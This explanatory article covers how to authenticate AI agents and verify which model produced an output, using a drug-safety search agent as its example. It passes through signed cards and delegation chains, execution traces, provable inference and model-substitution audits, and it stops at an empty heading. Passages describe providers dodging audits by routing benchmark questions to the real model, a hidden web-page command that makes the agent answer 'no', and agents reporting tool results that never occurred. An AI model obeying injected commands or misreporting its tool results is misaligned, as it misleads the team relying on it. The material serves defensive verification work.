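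A process that needs a credential requests one from an identity service on the same machine. The service identifies the process without a password by comparing facts from the operating system, such as which account started the process and which software package it came from, with a list drawn up by the vendor's administrators. If they match, the service issues a short-lived certificate or token that names the program, and replaces it before it expires. This removes the need to keep a permanent secret in a configuration file, which was one of NIST's complaints about API keys.

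Otsuka and colleagues compared ten standards, regulations and guidelines that bear on agent identity, and rated only this one and a related IETF effort as ready for production use. It also helps with the thousand copies under one credential, because each running copy can have its own short-lived certificate without anyone registering the copies one by one. The vendor can then tell which copy made which request.

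Such a certificate doesn't verify the program's output, a limit that Otsuka and colleagues describe as authenticating "the container and not the content". Many agent programs also run on the vendor's machine but send their text to a language model at another company. The identity service can inspect the program but not the model. An outside receiver also depends on the vendor's administrators, who decide which programs go on the list and what each name means. The drug-safety team could reasonably rely on such certificates within its own network, but the vendor's certificates give it little more than the vendor's claims about its own systems.

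### Signed agent cards

Before the orchestrator can send a question to the vendor's agent, it needs the agent's address and a description of what it does. In A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol from Google for agents to find and message one another, the operator publishes this information as an agent card. The card gives the agent's name, web address and skills, and the kinds of credential it accepts. An operator can sign the card so that a receiver can tell whether anyone has altered it.

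A signed card is still the vendor's own description, so the vendor can list "finds all reported adverse events" among the skills of an agent that misses many. If an intruder replaces the vendor's web address in the card with their own, the signature lets the orchestrator detect the change before it sends questions to the wrong agent. The signature also prevents the vendor from later denying that it made the claims in the card. It doesn't cover the messages the agent sends afterwards, which the two sides must authenticate separately. Otsuka and colleagues note that A2A leaves all decisions about identity and authorization to other protocols.

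### What it means to speak for someone

A signature, certificate or card gives a receiver information about the sender. When the search agent downloads an article at the drug-safety team's expense, the journal database also needs evidence that the team agreed to this. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) presents a logic for describing precisely how one party can act for another. The logic lets a receiver attribute statements to people, companies, programs and keys. "*A* says *s*" means that statement *s* comes from *A*. "*A* speaks for *B*", or *A* ⇒ *B*, means that a receiver may treat anything *A* says as though it came from *B*.

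Three rules do most of the work:

- If *A* ⇒ *B* and *A* says *s*, then *B* says *s*.
- If *A* ⇒ *B* and *B* ⇒ *C*, then *A* ⇒ *C*.
- If *B* says that *A* ⇒ *B*, then *A* ⇒ *B*. A party can appoint its own representatives but nobody else's.

Let *K* be the vendor's public key. Verifying the signature on the answer shows the orchestrator that *K* says "no". The certificate or key directory is evidence that *K* ⇒ vendor. By the first rule, the vendor says "no".

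The derivation ends there, because no further rule leads from "the vendor says there was no liver damage" to "there was no liver damage". Nobody has the right to decide whether the patients' livers were damaged. But if the database derives that the team says "send us this article", it can act immediately, because the team's subscription gives the team the right to request articles.

The plain "speaks for" relation gives an AI agent too much authority. If the team declared that the search agent speaks for it, the database would have to treat the agent's request to cancel the subscription as the team's own. Lampson and colleagues therefore also define a compound party, "*B* for *A*", meaning *B* acting with *A*'s consent. The database can put "search agent for drug-safety team" on its access list and let it download articles but not cancel anything. The compound name also includes both identities,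 so the database's log shows who acted and for whom.

Later versions of the logic limit the relation to a set of statements *T*, so that *A* speaks for *B* only regarding *T*. Suppose the orchestrator speaks for the team regarding *T*₁, and the search agent speaks for the orchestrator regarding *T*₂. A request from the search agent counts as the orchestrator's only if it is in *T*₂, and then as the team's only if it is also in *T*₁. The search agent therefore speaks for the team regarding *T*₁ ∩ *T*₂, the requests in both sets. Adding another agent to the chain can shrink this set but cannot enlarge it.

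### Tokens that name the user and the agent

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of relation in a form that existing websites could use. The scheme is meant to let a third party verify that the sender is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that the user has permitted what it is trying to do. It builds on OAuth 2.0, the protocol behind the "allow" button, and on OpenID Connect, an extension that lets a login provider tell other services who a user is.

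The proposal uses three tokens. The user's ID token comes from the login provider and is the same as in an ordinary login. The agent ID token identifies the agent and can include details such as its capabilities and known limits. The delegation token is new, and the user signs it. It lists what the agent may do and when the permission ends, and it refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes. A thief could not pair a stolen delegation token with a different agent's ID token, because the hash would not match.

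In the example, a manager on the drug-safety team logs in, registers the vendor's search agent with the login provider, and signs a delegation token that allows journal searches until Friday. The agent presents all three tokens to the database. The database verifies the signatures, compares the hashes, and checks that nobody has revoked the token. It then checks whether the request falls within the permission.

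That last check depends on how precisely the permission is worded. The manager might write "look up safety data only", but the database can't identify in advance which articles contain safety data. South and colleagues distinguish permission to perform a task from permission to use a resource, such as a folder or a list of journals. They recommend enforcing resource limits through machine-readable rules, which hold even if an attacker has tricked the agent. A language model could translate the manager's sentence into such rules for the manager to review. South and colleagues also warn that people who have to approve too many requests stop reading them. Resource rules can prevent the search agent from copying the whole database, but can't ensure that it reads the table on page 14.

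A credential that lists an agent's limits can also help accuracy indirectly. South and colleagues imagine a physician's text-only agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. One patient's record includes a video assessment, which the agent can't process. It produces a diagnosis from the text alone, with a routine caveat that the physician overlooks. If the agent's credential had listed the limitation, the portal could have asked a human to review the video. Similarly, a credential might list the search agent's inability to read scanned pages, so the orchestrator could treat a "no" about a trial report that exists only as a scan as unreliable. This works if the vendor knows its agent's limits and publishes them.

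Ordinary OAuth can also distinguish the user from the agent. If the search agent simply uses the manager's own token, the request appears to come from the manager, and the database's log doesn't show that software made it. An OAuth extension for exchanging tokens, which the IETF published in 2020, adds a separate field for the actor. The token then names the manager as the subject and the search agent as the party acting for the manager, much like "*B* for *A*" in the 1992 logic. This differs from the proposal of South and colleagues mainly in who signs the token. An authorization server signs the OAuth token, and the database relies on that server's record that the manager agreed. A delegation token signed by the manager is more direct evidence, but it requires users to have signing keys and look after them.

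### A chain of three grants

Agents often pass work to other agents. Suppose the vendor's search agent finds the trial report but asks a document agent at another company to read it. The document agent has to download the report from the journal database, where only the drug-safety team has an account. The team is allowed to search, download, export articles in bulk and manage the subscription. It passes on only some of these permissions, and each agent passes on fewer than it received.

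| Grant | From | To | Permission at the database | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drug-safety team | Orchestrator | Search, and download up to 500 articles on any trial in the review | Friday |
| 2 | Orchestrator | Vendor's search agent | Search, and download up to 10 articles on this trial | Tonight |
| 3 | Search agent | Document agent | Download the main report of this trial | In one hour |

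Otsuka and colleagues use the term scope attenuation for the rule that a grant may include only permissions contained in the grant before it. If *P*₀ is what the team may do and *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃ are the permissions in the three grants, then *P*₃ ⊆ *P*₂ ⊆ *P*₁ ⊆ *P*₀. Without this rule, the search agent could give the document agent the right to export articles in bulk, even though the search agent doesn't have that right itself.

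A chain of signatures would let the database check the rule for itself. The team signs grant 1, which contains the orchestrator's public key, the permission and the end date. The orchestrator signs grant 2, which contains the search agent's public key and a hash of grant 1. The search agent signs grant 3, which contains the document agent's public key and a hash of grant 2. The document agent sends all three grants to the database, along with a download request that it signs with its own key.

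The database needs only the team's public key beforehand. It uses that key to verify grant 1, takes the orchestrator's key from grant 1 to verify grant 2, and takes the search agent's key from grant 2 to verify grant 3. It also checks that no grant has broader permissions or a later end date than the grant before it. Finally, it uses the document agent's key to verify the request. If a hijacked search agent wrote "export in bulk" into grant 3, the database would reject the grant because grant 2 doesn't include that permission.

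Some problems remain even with every signature in place. The rule compares each grant only with the one before it, so the search agent, whose own limit is 10 downloads, could hire ten document agents and allow each of them 10. Together those grants would permit 100 downloads, so the database has to count downloads for the whole branch. If the team withdraws grant 1 on Wednesday, grants 2 and 3 should lapse with it, but their signatures remain valid, so the database has to check with the team or its server whether grant 1 still stands. Comparing grants also requires all the companies to describe permissions in the same terms. A program can easily confirm that 10 downloads are fewer than 500, but not that "read the safety section" falls within "review the trial".

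### Where current standards lose the chain

The search agent's simplest option is to pass its own token to the document agent. The database then logs the request as coming from the search agent, with no record of the document agent. If the document agent uses its own account instead, the database can identify it but has no evidence that the team agreed to the request. The download may well succeed in both cases, which is probably why nobody notices the missing information until there is a dispute.

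The OAuth extension for exchanging tokens comes closer. A token can list the document agent as the current actor and, nested inside that entry, the search agent and the orchestrator as earlier actors. But under the standard, the earlier actors are listed for information only, and the receiving service must base its decision on the current actor and the token's main contents. The database also doesn't receive the earlier grants, so it relies on the authorization server to have reduced the permission at each exchange. If several companies are involved, there may be several such servers. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles a single delegation well but lacks a way to chain them. In April 2026 they found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several delegations.

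The other methods do not close this gap. SPIFFE certificates identify a process but not whose authority it has. The delegation token of South and colleagues ties one user to one agent, so the manager would have to sign again for the document agent or let the search agent sign in the manager's place. The OpenID Foundation has proposed that when an agent needs a human's consent, a server ask for it through a separate channel, such as a phone. Otsuka and colleagues object that people can't answer such requests as fast as agents make them. An IETF draft architecture combines existing standards and gives an agent two identities, its own and its principal's, but its security sections were still unwritten when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it.

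Meunier and Major place delegation outside Web Bot Auth. In one of their examples, Alice's agent uses a remote browser, a service that fetches web pages on request. The agent signs the request, and the browser service adds a second signature that also covers the agent's. Verifying both signatures shows a website that the service forwarded the agent's signed request, but not that the agent authorized the service to act for it, because neither signature covers a statement granting that permission.

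All of this concerns permissions, which pass from the team down to the document agent, but the answer travels back up. The document agent reads the report and sends "no" to the search agent, which passes it on under the vendor's signature. The orchestrator can verify that the "no" came from the vendor, but it can't tell that another company's agent read the report. If the team relies on the vendor's published test, with 3 missed findings in 200 trials, it is using the record of an agent that never opened this report.

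In the 1992 logic, the vendor can avoid this by quoting the document agent. The orchestrator then receives "the vendor says that the document agent says 'no'" instead of "the vendor says 'no'", and can look for the document agent's own record. To make the quotation checkable, the vendor would send the document agent's signed answer along with the vendor's own signature. Vendors have some reason not to quote, since doing so reveals their subcontractors. None of the standards above requires quotation, so a team that wants to know who read the report has to ask for it in its contract.

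## Proving which model and instructions produced an output

Even if the contract names the document agent, the vendor's signature on the "no" doesn't show that this agent produced it. The signature would be just as valid if a cheaper model had written the answer, an employee had changed it from "yes", or somebody had typed it by hand. Some operators may already have done this. *VET Your Agent*, in which Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues at Oxford propose a remedy, cites developers who posed as their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain, and others who allegedly altered an agent's outputs to advertise crypto tokens. Its sources for these cases are posts on the social network X, which are weak evidence of how common the practice is.

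If the vendor's agent uses another company's language model, either company could cheat. The vendor could alter the instructions, the search results or the final answer, and the model provider could run a smaller model than the one the vendor pays for. A proof that rules out cheating by the vendor may not rule out cheating by the model provider.

### An agent as a core and its tools

Grigor and colleagues focus on the vendor's side. They assume that the host, the company that controls the agent's machine, may swap models, tamper with inputs, and invent or withhold outputs, but can't break standard cryptography. Their method, Verifiable Execution Traces (VET), lets a receiver check an output against the agent's declared configuration without trusting the host.

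They define an agent as a pair, *A* = (Core, *𝒯*). The core is the language model. It takes the transcript so far, *h*, and returns some text *y* and a set of tool calls. *𝒯* is the set of tools that the agent may use, each of which turns one string into another. After each step, the agent's software adds the tools' results to the transcript and gives it back to the core. The record of all the steps is the execution trace,

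*τ* = ((*y*⁰, *T*⁰), (*y*¹, *T*¹), …, (*y*ⁿ, *T*ⁿ)),

where *T*ʲ lists the tool calls made at step *j*, with their inputs and results. The trace behind the "no" might have three steps.

| Step | Text from the core | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Find the trial" | Search the journal database for the registration number | Two articles |
| 1 | "Read the main report" | Download the first article | The abstract only |
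| 2 | "no" | None | None |

The team could see from this trace that the agent never opened the table of adverse events, which the answer alone would not have shown.

An output is authentic if it appears in a valid trace, either as text from the core or as the input to a tool. *L* is the set of authentic outputs. The host computes a proof *π* = Prove(*m*, *τ*) for an output *m*, and the receiver computes Verify(*m*, *π*), which returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject.

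The scheme has to be complete, which means that an honest host always passes. For every valid trace *τ* and every output *m* in it,

Pr[Verify(*m*, Prove(*m*, *τ*)) = 1] = 1.

It also has to be sound, which means that a dishonest host almost never passes. For any host *H* with realistic computing power,

Pr[*H* produces (*m*, *π*) with *m* ∉ *L* and Verify(*m*, *π*) = 1] ≤ negl(*λ*).

Here *λ* is a security parameter, such as key length, and negl(*λ*) shrinks faster than 1/*λ*, 1/*λ*² or any other inverse power of *λ* as *λ* grows.

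### Building the proof from parts

The host can prove each step separately. For a tool call, it proves that the tool returned result *r* for input *x*, and for a step by the core, it proves that the core returned *y* and those tool calls when given transcript *h*. The receiver verifies each proof and checks that the steps fit together, for example that the article the database returned in step 1 is the one the core read before answering in step 2.

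The composition theorem of Grigor and colleagues states that if the proof method for each part is complete and sound, so is the combination. If the parts fit together, a receiver could accept an inauthentic output only if at least one part's proof were forged, which soundness makes almost impossible. The total risk of forgery is at most the sum of the risks for each part. If a trace has 20 parts and a host can forge each with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, its chance of forging at least one is at most 20 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is below 2⁻⁹⁵.

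The combination resists only those adversaries that every part resists:

Adv(*A*) = Adv(Core) ∩ Adv(tool 1) ∩ Adv(tool 2) ∩ …

If the proof for the journal search relies on a secure chip and the vendor can extract the chip's key, the vendor can give the model a fabricated report. Even a flawless proof that the model answered "no" to that report is then worthless. The theorem follows quickly from the definitions, but it's useful in practice because it lets a vendor prove the model's part by one method and the database's part by another.

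### The Agent Identity Document

A receiver can verify a trace only if it knows which components the agent should have. The Agent Identity Document (AID) lists the core and each tool, with a description of each and the data needed to verify its proofs. The agent's identifier is a hash of the whole document, ID = Hash(AID), so any edit changes it.

In a sample AID, the entry for the core lists a dated version of GPT-4o and the web address where the host reaches it. It also includes the public key of the service that will vouch for the session, and the hashes of two small programs, one that writes requests to the model and one that reads its responses. The agent's instructions are part of the request-writing program, so a receiver can compare the request the host sent with the one this program should have written.

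This comparison requires the receiver to see the request. VET lets a host black out secret parts of it, such as its account key or proprietary instructions. Hiding the account key does no harm. But if the vendor hides its instructions, the team can't tell whether they included "if the report is unclear, answer no" unless the vendor adds a further proof about the hidden text. Vendors are likely to hide their instructions because they often regard them as trade secrets.

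Grigor and colleagues tried the method on VeriTrade, a trading agent they built. It collects prices from one public service and market sentiment from another, asks Claude Haiku 4.5 what to do, and places orders on a decentralised exchange. The price and sentiment data are public, so the agent fetches them through a relay in secure hardware, which is fast but can read everything that passes through it. The calls to the model contain the account key and possibly private instructions, so the agent sends them through a notarised session, which keeps them secret. Each trade comes with a trace that anyone can check on a web page. Over 20 runs, a proven decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model calls also went through the relay. The delay hardly matters for an agent that trades periodically. The case study measured speed and did not test the agent against a dishonest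 host, so the case for VeriTrade's security rests on the theorem and its assumptions.

### What a dishonest vendor can still do

One of VET's assumptions is that every outside service in the AID behaves as specified and doesn't collude with the host. In the drug-safety example, VET therefore assumes that the model provider is honest. The proof shows that the provider's server returned "no", but not which weights the server ran.

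The host can also delay or withhold outputs, which lets it choose among them. The model's answers vary from run to run, and each comes with a valid trace. Suppose the search agent wrongly answers "no" one time in five, and the vendor wants a "no" because the drug's manufacturer is also a customer. If the vendor runs the agent ten times, it gets at least one "no" with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89, and can send that one with its proof. The team cannot know about the other nine runs. The host can also reuse an old proof, because the scheme doesn't establish when a run took place. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding timestamps or public random numbers, which would expose old proofs but not discarded runs. They acknowledge that their scheme authenticates single outputs and does not make agents independent of their hosts.

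### What each kind of proof costs

*VET Your Agent* compares several ways of proving a single part. The last column gives the paper's December 2025 estimates of each method's overhead relative to running the same part without a proof.

| Method | What it proves | Whom the receiver must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notarised web session | A named server sent this response to this request | The notary and the server's owner | 2–5 times |
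| Relay in secure hardware | The same | The chip's maker and the server's owner | About the same |
| Model in secure hardware | A particular program ran unaltered | The chip's maker | 1–1.3 times |
| Repeated execution by a committee | Most members got this result | A majority of the committee | One run per member |
| Repeated execution on challenge | Nobody has successfully disputed the result | An honest majority and at least one challenger | About the same, if nobody objects |
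| Cryptographic proof | The model that the provider committed to gives this output for this input | The source of the commitment | 100–10,000 times |

In an ordinary encrypted web connection, both ends share the same secret keys, so the vendor could write a false transcript afterwards and encrypt it correctly. A notarised session prevents this by having the vendor and a notary run the vendor's end together. Neither can complete the connection alone, and only the vendor can read the text. When the session ends, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript, a short value that fixes its contents without revealing them. The vendor can then show the team selected passages, which the team checks against the signed commitment. The method's main attraction is that the model provider doesn't have to change anything. But if the notary's signing key leaks, the vendor can forge whole conversations.

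Grigor and colleagues report that their method typically takes less than three times as long as a direct call, but their measurements support this only for short conversations. The first message took 1.16 to 1.77 times as long as a direct call, depending on the model. By the 32nd message, the range was 1.9 to 7.9 times, and four of the five models exceeded three. The overhead grows because each request contains the whole conversation so far, and the notary has to process all of it. It is greatest for fast models, whose computing time hides less of the delay. The test messages were also small, at about 500 bytes sent and 1 KB received. A 10,000-word trial report is roughly 60 KB, close to the 64 KB limit on each session in the researchers' set-up. A search agent that reads whole reports would probably take more than three times as long as it would with direct calls.

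Secure hardware, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. The chip signs a statement containing a hash of the program, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If the model runs inside and the hash covers its weights and instructions, the team receiving the answer learns which ones produced it. But when the model belongs to another company, that company has to provide the hardware and the signed statements. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents related hardware as a way to protect model weights and users' data, so providers have other reasons to install it. The chip is the weak point because it sits in the building of the party the team distrusts. Researchers have extracted signing keys from such chips, and an owner with a stolen key can sign statements about programs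 that never ran.

Repeated execution needs no special hardware, but whoever repeats the run needs the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models. The same input must also give exactly the same output, which is hard to guarantee because models normally calculate with rounded numbers, and the result depends on the order in which the hardware adds them. That order changes with the machine and with how many other requests it is handling. Some methods therefore accept approximate agreement. In TOPLOC, for example, the provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal values, and a checker with the same model tests whether its own values are close enough.

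A receiver who can check answers by rerunning them doesn't need to rerun them all. If the team reruns a random 5% of answers and can always recognise a substitute, a vendor that substitutes the model 100 times has a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of going undetected. Random checks are therefore likely to catch frequent substitution, but any single answer, such as the "no" about liver damage, has a 95% chance of not being rerun.

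### Cryptographic proofs in 2026

In a cryptographic proof of inference, the provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. For each answer, it then computes a proof that those weights turn this input into this output. Anyone with the commitment, the input and the output can check the proof without the weights. If the proof reveals nothing else about the weights or the calculation, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

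In late 2025, such proofs were far too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 44 minutes for each token (here a word or word fragment, not a credential) that a model with 7 billion parameters produced. Grigor and colleagues therefore thought cryptographic proofs were suitable only for small models and tools.

Anthropic published a much faster prototype, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that the work was motivated by users' inability to tell whether a routing service has substituted a cheaper model or an attacker has altered the text. The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype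 for MoE models* (2026), one graphics processor handles about 110 tokens per second, and a computer without a graphics processor can check a proof in about 20 seconds. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), citing Anthropic's technical paper, reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. FlashProve still needs 72 to 94 times as much processor time as ordinary serving. This is just below the range in the table, but it was achieved on a model that the 2025 estimate considered out of reach.

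In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes a second system from the same month, which generates proofs for models with about 30 billion parameters. One graphics processor proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation it covered. This ratio isn't directly comparable with FlashProve's, because Solberg measured against his own serving program, while Anthropic measured against a widely used public one.

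The gains don't extend to every tool. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (September 2026), a general-purpose prover running on 32 processor threads took 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, with an input of only 16 tokens.

Much of the saving in Sable comes from the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier confirm a huge sum without adding it up. Suppose the prover claims that a polynomial *g* in *n* variables adds up to *c* when every variable runs over 0 and 1, which makes 2ⁿ terms. The prover sums *g* over all the variables except the first and sends the result, a polynomial *g*₁ in that one variable. The verifier checks that *g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = *c*. It then picks a random number *r*₁, fixes the first variable at *r*₁, and makes *g*₁(*r*₁) the total the prover must justify in the next round. After *n* rounds, the verifier only has to check the single value *g*(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ).

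If the original claim is false, it passes the verifier's checks with probability at most *nd*/|*F*|, where *n* is the number of variables, *d* is the highest power of any variable, and |*F*| is the number of values from which the verifier picks its random numbers. For a sum of about a billion terms, *n* is 30. With *d* = 3 and the |*F*| ≈ 2¹²⁴ that Sable uses, a false claim passes with probability below 2⁻¹¹⁷. Solberg expresses the model's matrix multiplications and its other steps as sums of this kind. In practice, the prover takes each random number from a hash of everything it has sent so far, so no verifier has to be present during the proof.

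### What the new proofs leave out

These proofs apply to exact whole-number arithmetic, so both projects had to replace the usual decimal calculations with a slightly different, whole-number version of the model. In Sable, this version's top-ranked next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions on a standard text. For FlashProve, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers found no reply among 192 from ordinary serving that matched the whole-number model's top-ranked token at every position. A provider therefore has to serve the whole-number version to offer proofs, and an error rate measured on the original may not carry over. The loss of quality can be small, however. On two Qwen3 models, Sable's version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

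The length of the input matters more for the liver question. FlashProve handles 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, which is enough for the trial's abstract but not for the report. Its standard setting proves only one token of the answer, which is enough for a "no". Sable proved 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds, enough for many trial reports. At the same price per second, that proof would cost about 28 cents. An agent that calls the model ten times with inputs of that length would need ten such proofs, which would take more than an hour on one processor.

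Sable also prevents the provider from selecting a convenient answer by running the agent repeatedly. The model's random choices depend on a number supplied by the client, the prompt and the commitment to the weights, so a question sent with a given number has exactly one valid answer. The provider could still refuse to answer until the client sends a number that produces the answer the provider wants, so Solberg advises clients to count refusals. The proof also covers where the model stopped, so the provider can't cut "no, except in the high-dose group" down to "no".

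To check a Sable proof, however, the client must see the complete input, including any instructions the provider put before the question, so a vendor that keeps its instructions secret can't use Sable. A company with secret weights can't use it either, because each proof reveals a few of them and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the model. FlashProve hides the weights. Song (2026) claims that *FlashProve-Next* also hides the instructions and works with ordinary decimal arithmetic and random sampling. But Song is a single independent researcher, the main result is for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the argument that the fastest version reveals nothing is still incomplete.

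A proof also doesn't identify the committed model, so the receiver has to get the commitment from a source it trusts. Solberg warns that this source must never be the server under suspicion. If the model's weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment. If the model is secret, an outside evaluator could test it and publish the results under the same commitment, so users would know the results apply to the model answering them. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants at a 2026 workshop on AI verification gave this use considerable attention, and its summary describes the use as feasible with current methods.

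Some researchers accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for speed. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the internal values of a run but reveals only those on one path through the network. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds and checking about 12, while an older complete proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds. Tampering that doesn't affect the chosen path can go unnoticed, so this method, like rerunning 5% of answers, works best against a provider that cheats often.

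### Testing a model from its answers

Few services offer any of these proofs. Ticong notes that Anthropic has announced no plans to add FlashProve to its commercial products. A receiver who sees only answers has to infer the model from them.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) established a statistical way to identify which model produced an output. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The study used a million completions from five models, including compressed and watermarked versions.

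Such a test can require hundreds of answers. Suppose, in a simplified case, that the real model answers "no" to a question 90% of the time and the cheaper substitute does so 85% of the time. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest provider and wants an 80% chance of catching a dishonest one needs about 680 answers from each model. With 200 from each, the chance of catching the substitute falls to about a third. Real tests need fewer answers because they compare whole passages, which carry more information than one word. The drug-safety team would therefore learn more by asking the search agent for a paragraph than for a one-word answer.

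*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that scores each answer from a service and ranks it among the scores of answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely. With 99 answers from the trusted copy, the service's answer should come first on about one prompt in a hundred, and last equally often. If it comes first or last much more often, that suggests a different model. The paper tries the test on compressed models, models with further training, models with altered instructions intended to remove safeguards, and complete replacements.

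Fingerprinting is a way to identify which known model a service resembles. A developer can train a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, or a tester can look for prompts that different models answer in characteristic ways. Neither method helps much against the most common way providers save money, which is to compress the advertised model by storing its weights with fewer digits. A compressed model still behaves mostly like the original, and the paper on rank tests cites earlier work in which fingerprints failed to detect the compression.

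*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) combined the two approaches in an audit of "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models. The audit covered three resellers and eight model configurations, using fingerprints first and then a statistical comparison of answers to questions from four public benchmarks. At one reseller, the services sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed from the official models' on two benchmarks, in mathematics and science, and the fingerprints also suggested a mismatch. The statistical test flags an honest service 5% of the time, so an auditor who ran 32 tests on honest services would expect one or two false alarms. Agreement between the two methods makes a false alarm less likely. A difference doesn't prove fraud, since a reseller might have added its own instructions to an authentic model. A service that passes has matched the official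 one only on the questions that the auditor asked.

### How a provider can defeat the tests

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses four ways a provider can avoid detection when it substitutes another model for the one it advertises. It can use a compressed version of the advertised model, whose answers barely differ from the original's. It can send only some requests to the substitute. It can recognise benchmark questions and send those to the advertised model. It can also withhold information that would make a test more sensitive, such as the probabilities that the model assigned to each word.

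A provider can easily make substitution harder to detect by mixing the two models. In the simplified case above, a provider that uses the substitute for one request in five answers "no" 89% of the time, instead of the 85% it would if it used the substitute for every request. To detect the substitution as reliably as before, the tester needs about 14,700 answers from each side instead of 680. However, the provider saves less money, because it still runs the expensive model for the other four requests.

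Recognising test questions is the more serious problem, because a provider that can do so could use a different model for all ordinary work and still pass. Public benchmarks are easy to recognise, so the drug-safety team could instead test with questions from its own past reviews, worded and timed like its daily requests.

The team would still lack a trusted copy to compare with. The tests above are for models, but the vendor sells an agent with private instructions, its own search index and perhaps a subcontractor. Even if the vendor named the model and the team could run it, the team's copy would answer differently without those other parts. The team can instead compare the agent with its own past answers by asking it the same questions every month. A shift would show that something had changed, though the cause could be the model, the instructions or new articles in the index. This comparison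 wouldn't reveal the cheaper model if the vendor had used it since the contract began.

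## Why an authenticated message can still be false

Suppose the vendor gives the drug-safety team everything an identity check can use. It signs its answer, "no," together with the question and the trial's registration number, its certificate is valid, and it supplies a proof that the advertised model and instructions produced the answer. The orchestrator can conclude that the vendor's search agent answered "no" to this question. To conclude that the trial reported no liver damage, it needs four more premises, each of which can be false even when all the signatures are valid.

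| Premise | How it can fail in the example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody manipulated the agent | A web page about the trial contains a hidden command to answer "no", and the agent obeys it | A record of everything the agent read, and tests with commands planted on purpose |
| The agent was competent on this question | It reads that nine patients had very high ALT, a liver enzyme, and doesn't recognise a sign of liver damage | Its error rate on similar trials with known findings |
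| Nobody meant to deceive | The drug's manufacturer is also the vendor's customer, and the vendor tells the agent to answer "no" when in doubt | The agent's full instructions, a list of the vendor's clients, and contract penalties for false answers |
| The inputs were sound | The database holds an early version of the report, which the journal later corrected | A comparison with the publisher's current version |

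Manipulation and unsound inputs are easy to confuse because both can come from the same web page. An agent that obeys a command hidden in the page has mistaken data for an instruction. But if the page falsely states that no patient had liver trouble, an agent that repeats this has read the page correctly. Preventing agents from obeying web pages therefore doesn't stop them from repeating false statements.

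Besides medical knowledge, competence includes reporting tool results accurately. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a proposal for attaching evidence to agents' messages, cites earlier work showing that language models report tool results that never occurred. The search agent could therefore answer "no" after a failed download.

A signature helps only indirectly against deliberate deception. In Ghosh's words, "a lying agent that signs with its own key signs its own lie." But the signature prevents the vendor from later denying that its agent gave the answer, which makes a contract penalty easier to enforce.

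Even if all four premises hold, the physician can draw the wrong conclusion. If the investigators left the liver findings out of their report, "no" is the correct answer to the team's question, but it doesn't show that the drug is safe for the liver.

### How much authentication can add

Let *a* be the probability that a message is authentic. Let *r* be the agent's accuracy, which the team can estimate by testing it on trials with known findings, and let *f* be the accuracy of a forged message. Every message is either authentic or forged, so the probability that it is correct is an average of the two accuracies, weighted by how likely each case is:

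P(correct) = *a*·*r* + (1 − *a*)·*f*

If *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, and the inbox is so open that *a* is only 0.6, the probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If signatures raise *a* to 0.999, the probability rises to about 0.90.

Writing the formula as *f* + *a*(*r* − *f*) makes the limit easier to see. When *f* is below *r*, the result rises in a straight line from *f* to *r* as *a* goes from 0 to 1, so it can't exceed *r*. In the example, eliminating the last 0.1% of forgeries would add only 0.0007. Halving the agent's error rate from 10% to 5% would add about 0.05, roughly 70 times as much. A team that already verifies signatures should therefore spend any additional money on improving the agent's accuracy.

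Forged messages can also be more accurate than authentic ones. If an employee of the vendor secretly corrects the agent's mistakes by hand, a check that removes the employee's answers makes the results less accurate.

The value of *f* depends on what the forger wants. A forger who wants every drug to look safe will always answer "no", which is correct for every trial without liver findings. If 80% of trials have none, *f* is 0.8, and raising *a* from 0.6 to 0.999 improves the average result only from 0.86 to 0.90. But this forger is always wrong on trials with liver findings. If the agent's accuracy on those trials is also 0.9, the same increase in *a* raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.54 to 0.90. The average therefore greatly understates how much authentication helps in the cases that matter most to the physician.

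Prompt injection lowers *r* and leaves *a* unchanged, because the message still comes from the right agent. Suppose the agent has an accuracy of 0.9 on clean documents, but commands planted in documents affect one question in ten and reduce its accuracy on those to 0.2. Its overall accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, and better signatures can't raise it.

### Three generals and one traitor

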